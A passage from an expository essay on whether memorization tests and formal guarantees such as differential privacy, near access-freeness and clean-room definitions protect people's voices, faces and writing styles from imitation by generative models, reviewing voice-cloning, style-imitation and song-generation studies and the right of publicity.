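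In copyright, some people do treat memorization as a proxy for infringement. Haviv and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers widely assume that memorization signals infringement, and that a German court relied heavily on research based on this assumption in a case against OpenAI.

### Differential privacy

A test can only try some prompts, so finding no copies never proves that there are none. Differential privacy offers a proof instead. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

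$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record has no effect on these probabilities.

Google's developers trained *VaultGemma* in this way. For each piece of text, the training program computes how the model's parameters would change, shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined changes. The noise hides the contribution of any one piece. This method also makes the model less useful. By the developers' own comparison, it is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

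The guarantee is much broader than a memorization test because $S$ can be any set of models. For example, $S$ could be the models that draw a recognisable picture of a particular woman when a user types her name. The formula then limits how much one photograph can raise the probability that training produces such a model, without an overlap measure. But the limit is weak when the data hold many photographs of her. If there are 200, then $D'$ still holds 199, and a model trained on $D'$ may draw her just as well.

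To cover all $k$ of her records, one can apply the formula $k$ times, removing one record at each step. With $\delta=0$ this gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{-k})\in S],$$

where $D_{-k}$ is the dataset without any of them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes the general point that protection declines exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a model trained without the woman's pictures has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to draw her:

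| Her records in the data | Largest factor allowed, $e^{0.1k}$ | Resulting limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | about 22,000 | about 2% |
| 200 | about 485 million | none |

From 139 records on, the formula permits a probability above 1, which is no limit. Verma and colleagues put the lowest threshold for faces at 234 images, so the guarantee stops setting any limit before a model has been trained on enough pictures of someone to learn their face.

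The example is generous because 0.1 is a strict setting. According to *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), only values up to 1 give meaningful protection in theory, though values up to 10 have blocked actual attacks. *VaultGemma* has $\varepsilon\le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can multiply a probability by up to 7.4. The developers sampled some documents as many as seven times and counted each copy separately. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the simple group bound on that factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

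These figures are worst cases. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) notes that tighter bounds exist for the usual training method, and a model may reveal far less than its bound permits. But a developer who assumes that it does is relying on evidence about the model's behaviour, because the proof does not guarantee it.

### Protecting all of a person's records together

The remedy is to count all of a user's data as one unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in all the examples from one user. It rejects stretching a per-record guarantee over many records because of the "prohibitive privacy cost". *Mind the Privacy Unit!* describes a training method that averages the model changes computed from all of a user's records and treats the average as a single contribution. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ per user, a woman's 200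 records together can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

This would protect her against a model that learned her face or voice in training, provided that the developer knows which records are hers. Most schemes group records by who wrote or supplied them, but a politician's face is in pictures by hundreds of photographers, and a singer's voice is in clips that fans upload. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* states that the method protects someone only as far as withholding that person's own data would.

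Suppose the developer solves this too and groups every record by the people who appear in it. The guarantee still has no bearing on a reference sample. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, sets out the relevant property, which is that a differentially private model keeps its guarantee when someone combines it with outside information. Let $r$ be a recording of the woman that a user supplies, let $f$ be the process that uses the model and $r$ to make new speech, and let $R$ be the set of outputs in which her family recognises her. Then

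$$\Pr[f(M(D),r)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(M(D'),r)\in R]+\delta.$$

Here $D'$ contains none of her recordings. But a voice-cloning model does not need them to imitate her, so the probability on the right may be high, say 95%. The formula limits only how much her recordings can change that probability. Even with perfect privacy, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero and her recordings make no difference, the model trained on $D$ can still imitate her in 95% of attempts.

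### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, designed a related guarantee for copyright. For each copyrighted work $C$, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to it. In its stricter version, a model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

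The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as all those substantially similar to a certain poem. If the safe model would produce an output in that set once in a trillion attempts, and $k=10$, then $p$ produces one at most about once in a billion attempts.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the data into halves, with each copyrighted work in only one, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a text that only it has learned half the time. The other model gives that text a probability of zero, so the combined model never recites it. The combined model produces only outputs that both models could produce.

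Keeping what both models learned does not protect a singer's voice. If the data include 400 songs by one singer, each half gets about 200, and both models may learn to sound like her. The combined model will then suppress any single song but preserve her voice. The formula permits this because, when $C$ is one song, the safe model has still learned from the other 399. If $p$ and the safe model produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, then $k=0$, the best possible value, even if every output sounds like her.

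Vyas and colleagues deliberately define $C$ as a single piece and exclude an artist's whole body of work, because nobody can own the copyright in a style. They also discuss a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for it back. The safe model would also return the text, so the condition holds. They consider this reasonable and compare it with pasting text into a word processor. Uploading someone's voice is similar, except that the system can use the voice to generate things the person never said.

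A developer could define $C$ more broadly. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, ask whether the unit should be a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one volume or the whole series. If the unit were everything by or about one person, near access-freeness would be close to differential privacy for whole persons, and would fail in the same way when the user supplies a reference sample. Chen and colleagues also report that the guarantees Vyas and colleagues achieved had $k$ between about 10 and 1,000. Even $k = 10$ allows a factor of about 1,000. That can still be a useful limit for a long text, which a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce by chance, but it is less useful for a voice, which listeners may recognise from a single sentence.

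### Clean rooms

Cohen's paper shows that near access-freeness can fail even at its original task. A model can satisfy one version of the condition and still return a copyrighted work word for word when a user describes only the ideas in it. Because the limit applies to each prompt separately, a user can also recover an entire dataset a little at a time.

Cohen's alternative borrows the idea of a clean room from engineering. A clean-room team builds a compatible product from a description of a rival's product without seeing the original, so any similarity is independent. Cohen imagines a model trained after the developer has removed a copyrighted work and everything derived from it. A user is *β-blameless* if, when using such a model, the user has at most probability $\beta$ of producing something substantially similar to a work it never had access to. Training is *(κ,β)-clean* if every β-blameless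 user has at most probability $\kappa$ of copying with the real model.

Differentially private training meets this definition if no copyrighted work is the source of more than one item in the dataset. With $N$ copyrighted works represented in the data, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta.$$

Cohen's example has $\varepsilon=5$ and 200,000 works. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk of copying. If we ignore $\delta$, the formula then requires $\beta$ to be about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which is too high for these figures. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, but calls the result mostly theoretical and thinks a dataset this clean is out of reach for training large general models.

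The definition is fairly clear about who is to blame for a copy. Applied to likeness, it would require at most one record of each person, which rules out almost any collection of news photographs. It also protects users from copying by accident, but doesn't protect people from users who imitate them. Someone who uploads a stranger's voice would produce a convincing imitation even in the clean room. Because that user is not blameless, the definition doesn't limit what they can do with the real model.

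### What carries over from copyright

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that differential privacy and near access-freeness are both too broad and too narrow for copyright. They are too broad because they restrict borrowing that copyright law allows. Anyone may reuse facts, ideas and works whose copyright has expired, and a parody may borrow protected material. The rap group 2 Live Crew took much of the lyrics and sound of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court sided with the group. A rule that limited the influence of Orbison's song on later songs would have suppressed the parody.

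Memorization tests are too narrow because protected material can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who had authorised only one of them. A model trained on the portraits could produce a picture that infringes Goldsmith's copyright, even if her photograph was never in its training data. Cohen accepts both criticisms but replies that nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. Cohen argues that a guarantee can be useful even if it is stricter than the law, as long as it is never more lenient.

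Both criticisms can be extended to likeness, though Elkin-Koren and colleagues do not do so. A guarantee strong enough to keep a president's face out of a model would also prevent the model from producing political cartoons of the president. A model can also learn a person's likeness from impressionists, look-alikes and fan drawings, which a developer might not count among that person's records.

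Haviv and colleagues go further, arguing that copyright infringement and memorization can each occur without the other. A model that repeats a phone number or a stock picture of a mannequin has memorized it without infringing. Their example of infringement without memorization is a set of new pictures of the video-game character Super Mario, none of which, to their knowledge, was in the training data. Copyright protects well-developed characters as well as particular images of them, so such pictures may infringe. This reasoning closely parallels the three-premise argument, with a protected character in place of a person.

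They recommend judging outputs by whether they are substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. The first three questions are still useful when an output resembles a person instead of a work. The fourth matters in copyright because the law permits two people to create the same thing independently. But if a father hears a synthetic voice on the phone that sounds like his daughter's, it matters much less to him whether the model had access to recordings of her.

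Likeness rights also protect a person's appearance, which copyright does not. Elkin-Koren and colleagues write that when two photographers take pictures of the same person, some similarity will come from "how this person looks, which is in the public domain". Haviv and colleagues add that an ordinary profile photograph has only thin protection, which covers exact copies but not new photographs of the same subject. A test that followed copyright law perfectly would therefore ignore the features by which people recognise a face, and would not flag a convincing new photograph of a woman who never posed for it.

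## Experiments that separate imitation from copying

Researchers can test whether imitation depends on copying by removing a person's recordings or writings from the training data, retraining the model from scratch and checking whether its output still resembles that person. Retraining is expensive, so many researchers instead score the same outputs for both overlap with existing material and resemblance to a person, then check whether the two scores are correlated. Researchers have run the retraining experiment on voices, and removing a person's recordings left the imitation almost unchanged. The evidence on writing and music comes mainly from comparing the two scores and is more mixed.

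### Cloning a voice from three seconds of speech

Meta trained its speech model VoiceBox to fill in hidden parts of recordings, using the surrounding audio and a transcript of the whole recording. The transcript supplies the missing words, but only the surrounding audio carries information about the voice, so the model learns to carry that voice over into the gap. To clone someone's voice, a user supplies about three seconds of their speech and a new sentence, which the model generates as if it were a missing part of the same recording.

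Like a diffusion model, VoiceBox starts from random noise and turns it into data in small steps. Let $x_1$ be a recording, represented as the strength of each frequency over time, and let $x_0$ be noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1 and asks the model $v$ for the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. Leaving out a very small constant, the model minimises the average of

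$$\big\| m\odot\big[(x_1-x_0)-v(w_t,y,c)\big]\big\|^2, \qquad w_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,$$

where $y$ is the transcript, $c$ is the visible part of the recording and $m$ limits the error to the hidden part. The speaker's name appears nowhere in the formula. The model's only guide to the voice is $c$, and at the time of use $c$ is the reference sample.

### Retraining without ten speakers

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data, or a certain person. Researchers often treat retraining from scratch without the data as the ideal, because the new model cannot contain traces of records it never received. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such retraining protects people from voice cloning.

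They trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of English speech from 7,000 speakers. They picked ten of these speakers at random, who averaged about 20 minutes of audio each, and trained a second model from scratch on everyone else. In each test, they gave a model three seconds of one of the ten voices and a different text to read. A speaker-recognition model compared the result with the speaker's real voice and produced a speaker similarity score.

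To interpret the scores, Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of real recordings. Pairs from the same person scored 0.66 on average, with half between 0.57 and 0.76. Pairs from different people scored 0.09 on average, with half between 0.02 and 0.17.

| Model | Similarity for the ten speakers | Similarity for people outside the data | Word errors for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
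| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Original, trained further on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Original, trained to move away from its old output for the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Original, after Kim and colleagues' own method | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The retrained model was trained without any recordings of the ten speakers, but it imitated them nearly as well as the original did. If we take 0.09 as the score for no resemblance, about 97% of the resemblance remained after retraining. The missing recordings may not explain all of the small drop, since the score for outsiders also fell slightly. Kim and colleagues conclude that leaving people out of the training data is "insufficient to protect voice style privacy".

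The retrained model is therefore a real example of the previous section's hypothetical voice-cloning system, which can imitate people whose recordings it never received.

The evidence from human listeners is less complete. Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar two recordings sounded. The original model's imitations of the ten speakers scored 4.44, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 3.89. The higher score may partly reflect recording conditions, because the instructions told listeners to consider background noise and other such features, which a model can carry over from the sample. Listeners did not rate the retrained model's imitations, so the claim that they would convince people depends on that model's speaker similarity score being close to the original's.

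In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) found much the same with a different speech model, F5-TTS. They chose ten speakers from its training data and trained the model further on the other speakers. Similarity for the ten went from 0.657 to 0.656. On its own, this is weaker evidence than retraining from scratch would provide, because the model had already learned from the ten and further training may not have erased the effect.

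Lee and colleagues also tested ten speakers who had never been in the training data. These speakers scored 0.668, slightly higher than the ten who had. The two groups come from different collections of recordings, so the small gap means little, but the scores give no sign that a person has to be in the training data for F5-TTS to clone their voice.

Cloning scores varied across datasets, and the unmodified F5-TTS scored only 0.217 on a set of acted emotional speech. Lee and colleagues give no figure for pairs of real recordings from that set, so the model may have imitated the voices badly, or the score may be unreliable when the same person sounds angry in one clip and sad in another.

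### Whether the reference sample does the copying

Someone could object that these experiments do not separate imitation from copying. Each imitation began with a real recording of the target, so the model may have copied the voice from that recording.

The objection is right that the voice came from the sample, since the retrained VoiceBox had no other source of information about the ten speakers. But the output is not the kind of copy that a memorization test checks for. The sample lasts three seconds and contains different words, while the output can contain any words the user types. A search for the same stretch of sound in both would normally find none, although a test of resemblance would find the same voice.

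Memorization tests also compare outputs with the training data, which may not include the voice sample a user supplies for cloning. A developer could add every user's samples to the comparison set, but would then need permission to keep them. The developer would also need a way to tell a stolen voice from a user's own, since both would produce the same kind of match.

The objection does limit what the experiments prove, because they concern models that receive a sample. When VoiceBox receives only a text, it speaks in a voice that varies with the random noise, and it would produce one of the ten voices only by chance. A system that offers a famous singer's voice by name has to store information about that voice somewhere, and deleting the singer's recordings before training might well prevent it from learning the voice. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the original VoiceBox had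 memorized any recordings. They showed that a model can imitate people without having memorized their recordings, but the original model may also have memorized some.

### Blocking a voice

The last row of the table shows that a developer can stop VoiceBox from imitating particular people, although not by deleting their data. Kim and colleagues trained the original model further. For most speakers the target $x_1$ was still the real recording, but when the visible audio $c$ came from one of the ten, the target was speech that the original model had generated from the same text without a sample, in a random voice.

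The training used random voices because, if the model always changed a blocked voice in the same way, such as by lowering its pitch, a user could reverse the change and recover the voice. After this training, similarity for the ten blocked voices fell to 0.169, just within the middle range for two different people, and listeners rated the likeness at 1.28 out of 5. The model's imitation of other people got only slightly worse. The method in the row above reached nearly as low a similarity score, but its 47% word error rate suggests that it did so largely by producing noise.

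The method also worked on a speaker the model had never been trained on, for whom similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. "Unlearning" is a misleading name for this, because there were no records of the person to forget. The model learned to recognise the voice and not to continue it, which required recordings of the voice. A developer who wants to protect someone this way therefore has to collect her speech, rather than delete it as they would to remove her records.

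Outsiders who can retrain the model can also restore a blocked voice. Further training on 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten speakers raised the similarity of the model's imitations of them to 0.735, higher than in the original model, although it then imitated everyone else badly. Training on one minute from each speaker did not restore the voices. Kim and colleagues point out that someone with enough recordings could train an ordinary speech model for one voice anyway.

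Protecting one person may restrict others who sound like them. Kim and colleagues tested this with samples from other speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to one of the ten protected speakers. Similarity for these voices dropped only from 0.637 to 0.622. This is encouraging, but blocking ten people is a much weaker test than blocking a million.

Lee and colleagues designed a block that needs no further training. While F5-TTS is generating speech, their program, called TruS, takes the model's internal numbers $X$ at selected layers and compares them with $P$, the average of the same numbers for 30 other speakers. The difference gives a direction associated with the blocked person:

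$$S=\frac{X-P}{\|X-P\|}, \qquad X'=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the second formula would remove everything in $X$ that points along $S$. Lee and colleagues use $\alpha=1.2$, which overshoots slightly. The program needs only one recording of the person, and it works about equally well for people inside and outside the training data:

| Model | Ten speakers in the data | Ten speakers outside the data |
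|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| F5-TTS with TruS | 0.477 | 0.488 |

A score of 0.488 is a substantial reduction but still far above the level that Kim and colleagues found for two different people, so some listeners might recognise the voice. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Kim and colleagues' method on F5-TTS, where it reduced similarity only to 0.510 and made imitation of other speakers noticeably worse. A block that works on one speech model may therefore be much weaker on another, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

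### Overlap and style in fiction

With text, the nearest equivalent of a voice is an author's style. A researcher can measure how much wording a passage shares with an author's books and, separately, how closely its style matches theirs. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built a set of tests called PSALM for this purpose. It uses a language model, GPT-5-nano, as a judge of two passages. There are ten evaluators:

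- two for style, covering writing style and narrative voice
- four for content, covering characters, plot, the sequence of scenes and the fictional world
- four for possible legal defences, such as parody and quotation

Each evaluator breaks its subject into parts. To score writing style, the judge compares vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, paragraph organisation and tone. It weighs these comparisons and chooses one of five verdicts, from "clearly different" (0) to "near-identical" (1). On 50 pairs of passages that Scharrenberg and Sun wrote to test it, the judge nearly always gave the score they intended. They describe this as evidence that the scores are stable, not that a court would agree with the scores.

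The researchers chose works by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 and translated passages into modern Dutch and English. They paired about 500 passages with requests for a scene in the style of the author or work, then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on these pairs. They then used an unlearning method that lowers the probability the model assigns to about 130 of the passages while trying to preserve its behaviour on the rest.

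The table shows how average scores changed for the 130 passages. The overlap column combines three measures: whether the output contains the whole passage, how many short word sequences the output and the passage share (BLEU), and ROUGE-L.

| Stage | Overlap | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| English, after fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
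| Dutch, before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Dutch, after fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Both languages, after unlearning | 0.11–0.13 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.23–0.31 |

When Scharrenberg and Sun gave the fine-tuned models the requests used in training, the models returned the original passages almost word for word. A copy has the same style as the original, so these outputs don't show whether a model can imitate a style without copying. Only the unlearned models can help show this, because they no longer repeat the passages. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that stylistic similarity can persist after verbatim copying stops.

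The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Some of the remaining style score was there before fine-tuning, since two pieces of fiction can be alike without either author having influenced the other. In English, style and overlap ended nearly the same amount above their starting points, 0.05 to 0.13 for style and 0.06 to 0.08 for overlap. The gap is clearer in Dutch, where style ended 0.15 to 0.23 above its starting point and overlap 0.07 to 0.09.

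The overlap average also includes a test that scores anything short of a complete copy as zero. Without that test, average overlap after unlearning was about 0.15 to 0.20, closer to the style scores. A difference of 0.1 on a judge's five-verdict scale also may not be equivalent to a difference of 0.1 in shared word sequences.

Scharrenberg and Sun also say that the unlearned models did not return to their original behaviour. But they cite a comparison of the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, on passages that were meant to be kept. This shows that unlearning had side effects, but not how much of the deleted authors' style survived. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that overlap and style can vary independently, and the Dutch results are the stronger part of that evidence.

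### Training for style without the wording

In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model an author's style while discouraging it from learning what the author wrote about.

Their method, EDITORS, has two stages. A language model first rewrites each training passage as plain statements that keep the events and people but drop the style. Wang and colleagues train a small add-on to the main model on these statements. They then examine the add-on to find the directions in the model's internal numbers to which it responds most strongly, on the assumption that these directions carry content. If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ strongest directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the program replaces an internal state $x$ at selected points in the model with

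$$x' = (I-VV^{\top})\,x.$$

This removes only the part of $x$ along those directions. A second add-on then learns from the author's original passages under this restriction, so it has to rely more on what remains, including style.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on books by 30 authors, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. They asked for passages with a given plot in a given author's style. Six classifiers predicted the author of each passage, and the style score reflects how well these predictions matched the target. BLEU measures word sequences shared with the author's training texts. Both scores are out of 100.

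| Method | Style score | BLEU overlap | Follows the requested plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructed by a prompt | 10.8 | 16.5 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the author | 44.3 | 47.2 | 59.6 |
| EDITORS, after a short period of ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| EDITORS alone | 55.1 | 27.4 | 68.2 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because they differ only in how the training began. Style scores are almost equal, but overlap is far lower without the initial fine-tuning. The extra copying therefore barely made the author more recognisable. Increasing $k$ from 4 to 16 similarly reduced overlap from 29.4 to 25.1 and changed the style score only modestly.

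In one example, Wang and colleagues asked for a story about a stranded group in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland. All six classifiers attributed the passage from EDITORS to Garland, but only two attributed the passage from ordinary fine-tuning to him.

The style score is partly circular, since four of the six classifiers were themselves built with EDITORS. The other two ranked the methods in the same order, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. No human readers judged the passages. EDITORS also reduced copying without eliminating it, since its overlap of 27.4 is well above the 16.5 for GPT-4, which barely imitated the authors. Still, this is better evidence than the unlearning experiment with Dutch fiction, because here the overlap changed a great deal while the style score held steady.

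### When imitation and copying go together

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a good deal of copying in both studies of fiction. It can also revive copying from books outside the fine-tuning data. In an experiment that Authors Alliance describes, models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by other authors, which they must have learned before the fine-tuning.

This is evidence that imitation and copying are related in practice. Fine-tuning a model to write like one novelist may make it more likely to repeat the books of several others, and a memorization test run before fine-tuning could miss this. Someone who finds that a fine-tuned model imitates an author well has good reason to look for copied passages too.

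Many people who want to imitate someone's writing will paste a few samples into a chatbot and ask for more, rather than fine-tune a model. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models in this way. They selected the 100 Amazon product reviewers with the most consistent style out of 3,227. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a new one about a different type of product. One prompt gave few instructions, while a longer one described features of style to imitate and told the model not to copy.

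Gupta and Ishihara scored the results with a model trained to recognise authors. It represents each text as a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists. They treated two texts as being by the same author if the distance was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated real pairs of texts by the same person from real pairs by different people.

| Texts compared | Average distance | Counted as the same author |
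|---|---|---|
| Two real reviews by one person | 0.197 | |
| Two real reviews by different people | 0.371 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro and the person imitated | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and the person imitated | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and the person imitated | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 and the person imitated | 0.449 | 0% |

GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 also scored 0%. Most of the models were further from the person they were imitating than a random other reviewer would be. The test favoured the models in one respect, because people with a consistent style were easier to imitate.

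The apparent success of Gemini 3 Pro was mostly copying. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, whereas the two halves of the reviewers' own texts had only 58 exact matches between them. The longer prompt told Gemini not to copy, but there were still 690 matches. Gemini's reviews also came closer to a person's style when they shared more words with the samples. The other five models mostly repeated the samples less than the reviewers repeated themselves, and their reviews hardly ever passed as the reviewers' own.

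This is the best evidence here that imitating an ordinary person's writing can be hard, and that a model may seem to succeed by copying. But Gemini copied from the prompt, so a memorization test would have detected the copying only if the same old Amazon reviews also happened to be in its training data. To detect this kind of copying reliably, a tester has to compare the output with the samples the user supplied.

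People might still miss the imitations, despite the low scores. The six models have recognisable habits of their own, and a separate classifier correctly identified the human reviews more than 95% of the time, but software may detect habits that a reader would not. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier studies in which readers failed to notice that a language model had imitated a particular author. They also cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues, in which more elaborate attacks fooled authorship software in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. All six models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

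A memorization test is therefore more useful for text than for voice. A speech model can imitate someone well from a short sample without repeating any of it. The most successful methods for imitating writers have tended to reuse more of the writers' wording, although EDITORS shows that much of this reuse is unnecessary.

### Faces and songs

Whether deletion prevents imitation depends largely on whether the user can supply what the model is missing. Someone cloning a voice supplies a sample, but someone asking for a picture of a named person supplies only the name, which the image model has to connect with a face it learned in training. If the thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated are right, removing a person's pictures would have a much larger effect than removing recordings had on VoiceBox. They did not test this by retraining, but their estimates make it unwise to apply the result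 for voices to every kind of generator.

Song generators fall between the two. A user can give them lyrics, which carry some information about an artist but none about the artist's voice. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) studied what one such generator, ACE-Step 1.5, does with this information. They collected the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 by each of 100 artists, and disguised any artist's name that appeared in that artist's own lyrics. They gave the model the lyrics with no description of the music and recorded its internal numbers as it worked.

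Next they trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from these numbers. For each song they averaged the numbers over all the words to get a single list $a$, and the classifier computed a score $Wa+b$ for every artist. They tested it on songs left out of its training:

| What the classifier received | Correct artist, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.0% |
| Word counts from the lyrics | 8.5% |
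| The model's first representation of the lyrics | 15.3% |
| The output of the part that processes lyrics | 34.4% |
| The finished song | 10.9% |
| The artist's original recording | 44.9% |

The artist is much easier to identify from the model's own processing than from the words alone, and some of this information reaches the finished song. Genre does not fully explain this, because when the classifier chose among 20 artists in the same genre, it still identified the artist for 12.8% to 20.8% of the finished songs, compared with 5% for guessing.

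This does not show that the songs sound like the artists. For the finished songs, Vohra and colleagues trained the classifier on other generated songs, not on the artists' recordings. It could therefore succeed if songs made from one artist's lyrics shared a trait, such as a fast delivery caused by long lines, even if none of them resembled the artist. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on the original recordings and apply it to the generated songs, or to ask listeners. Vohra and colleagues did not run a formal listening test.

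It is also unclear what the model learned from these artists. The developers of ACE-Step have not published its training data, and Vohra and colleagues chose popular songs because they were likely to be in it. A model that had learned how lyrics vary in general might tell 100 artists apart without having trained on any of them, much as VoiceBox can represent a voice outside its training data. Testing the model on lyrics by artists who were certainly absent from its training data would help to settle this.

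Another comparison separates copying from resemblance. ACE-Step can use a language model to write a description of the music from the lyrics and choose a tempo and key. Vohra and colleagues generated the songs again with this feature on, then used a program that recognises cover versions to search the 2,000 recordings for each song's original. The original appeared in the first ten results for 5.5% of the songs, compared with 2.2% when the feature was off and 0.5% by chance. But the artist became slightly harder to identify overall, with accuracy falling from 10.9% to 10.1%. Among rock artists, it fell from 20.8% to 13.0%.

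Vohra and colleagues listened informally to some of the songs the program had matched and heard closer musical similarities to the originals, but often with a different kind of voice or different instruments. They suggest that the model may be producing covers of songs from its training data. If so, a test for copied melodies could flag these songs even though no listener would mistake the singer for the original artist.

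## How resemblance harms individuals

Resemblance is often harmless. A singer may license a synthetic copy of her own voice and live off the royalties. Resemblance harms a person when three conditions hold:

1. An audience recognises the person in an output.
2. The person did not consent to that use.
3. The recognition sets back one of the person's interests, such as income, reputation or control over their own identity.

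The third condition is that the recognition itself must cause the harm. If a publisher replaces a narrator with a cheap synthetic voice, she loses the work whatever the voice sounds like, so resemblance doesn't cause that loss. Resemblance does harm her if customers buy the audiobooks because they think they hear her, or if another client turns her down because her voice now seems to belong to the publisher.

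Consent applies to particular uses, but a contract can make it hard to tell which ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), a reprinted *Washington Post* report, notes that many voice actors' contracts license their voices for a wide range of uses. An actor who hears her voice in an AI tool may find that she legally agreed to this use years before such tools existed.

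The setbacks vary, and so does the audience that matters:

| Setback | Example | Whose recognition matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | An advertiser hires a sound-alike after a singer declines | The advertisement's audience |
| False endorsement | A synthetic Taylor Swift advertises cookware | Shoppers |
| Sexual humiliation | Someone turns a colleague's photograph into a sexual picture | People who know her, or she alone |
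| Deception of others | A caller uses a daughter's voice to ask her father for money | The father |
| Loss of control over identity | A voice that listeners take for a radio host's reads scripts he would refuse | Listeners, and the host himself |

The cookware advertisement is a real case, which The Philadelphia Inquirer lists as a deepfake scam. The phone call costs the father the money, but it also harms the daughter, because a stranger has used his trust in her against him.

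Harming someone does not always wrong them. A comedian's impression may lose a politician votes without the politician's consent, yet most people would still defend the comedian. The three conditions identify who is worse off, but whether anyone should have to stop or pay depends on the defences.

### The right of publicity

In American law, the right of publicity comes closest to covering these harms. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code lets people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness". California also has a version of the right developed by judges, which protects a person's identity more generally.

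California's statute and its judge-made law treat imitation of a person differently. In *Midler v. Ford*, the Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not apply because the voice in the commercial was a backup singer's, not Bette Midler's, but it allowed her claim under the judge-made law. In Vanna White's case against Samsung, the same court held that what matters is whether a defendant has appropriated someone's identity, not how. Under that rule, a memorization test can provide at most indirect evidence of appropriation.

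The right of publicity does not cover many of the harms in the table. It mainly concerns commercial uses, so it does little for the deceived father or the humiliated colleague, who have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud. It also protects famous people better than others. The *Midler* ruling covers only distinctive, widely known voices, which excludes most working voice actors, even if millions of people have heard them.

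### The NotebookLM voice

The most informative case so far concerns NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews, which turns the documents into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic hosts, a man and a woman. David Greene had presented the American public radio programme *Morning Edition* to some 13 million listeners. That autumn a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, and guessed they were "probably the 148th person to ask this".

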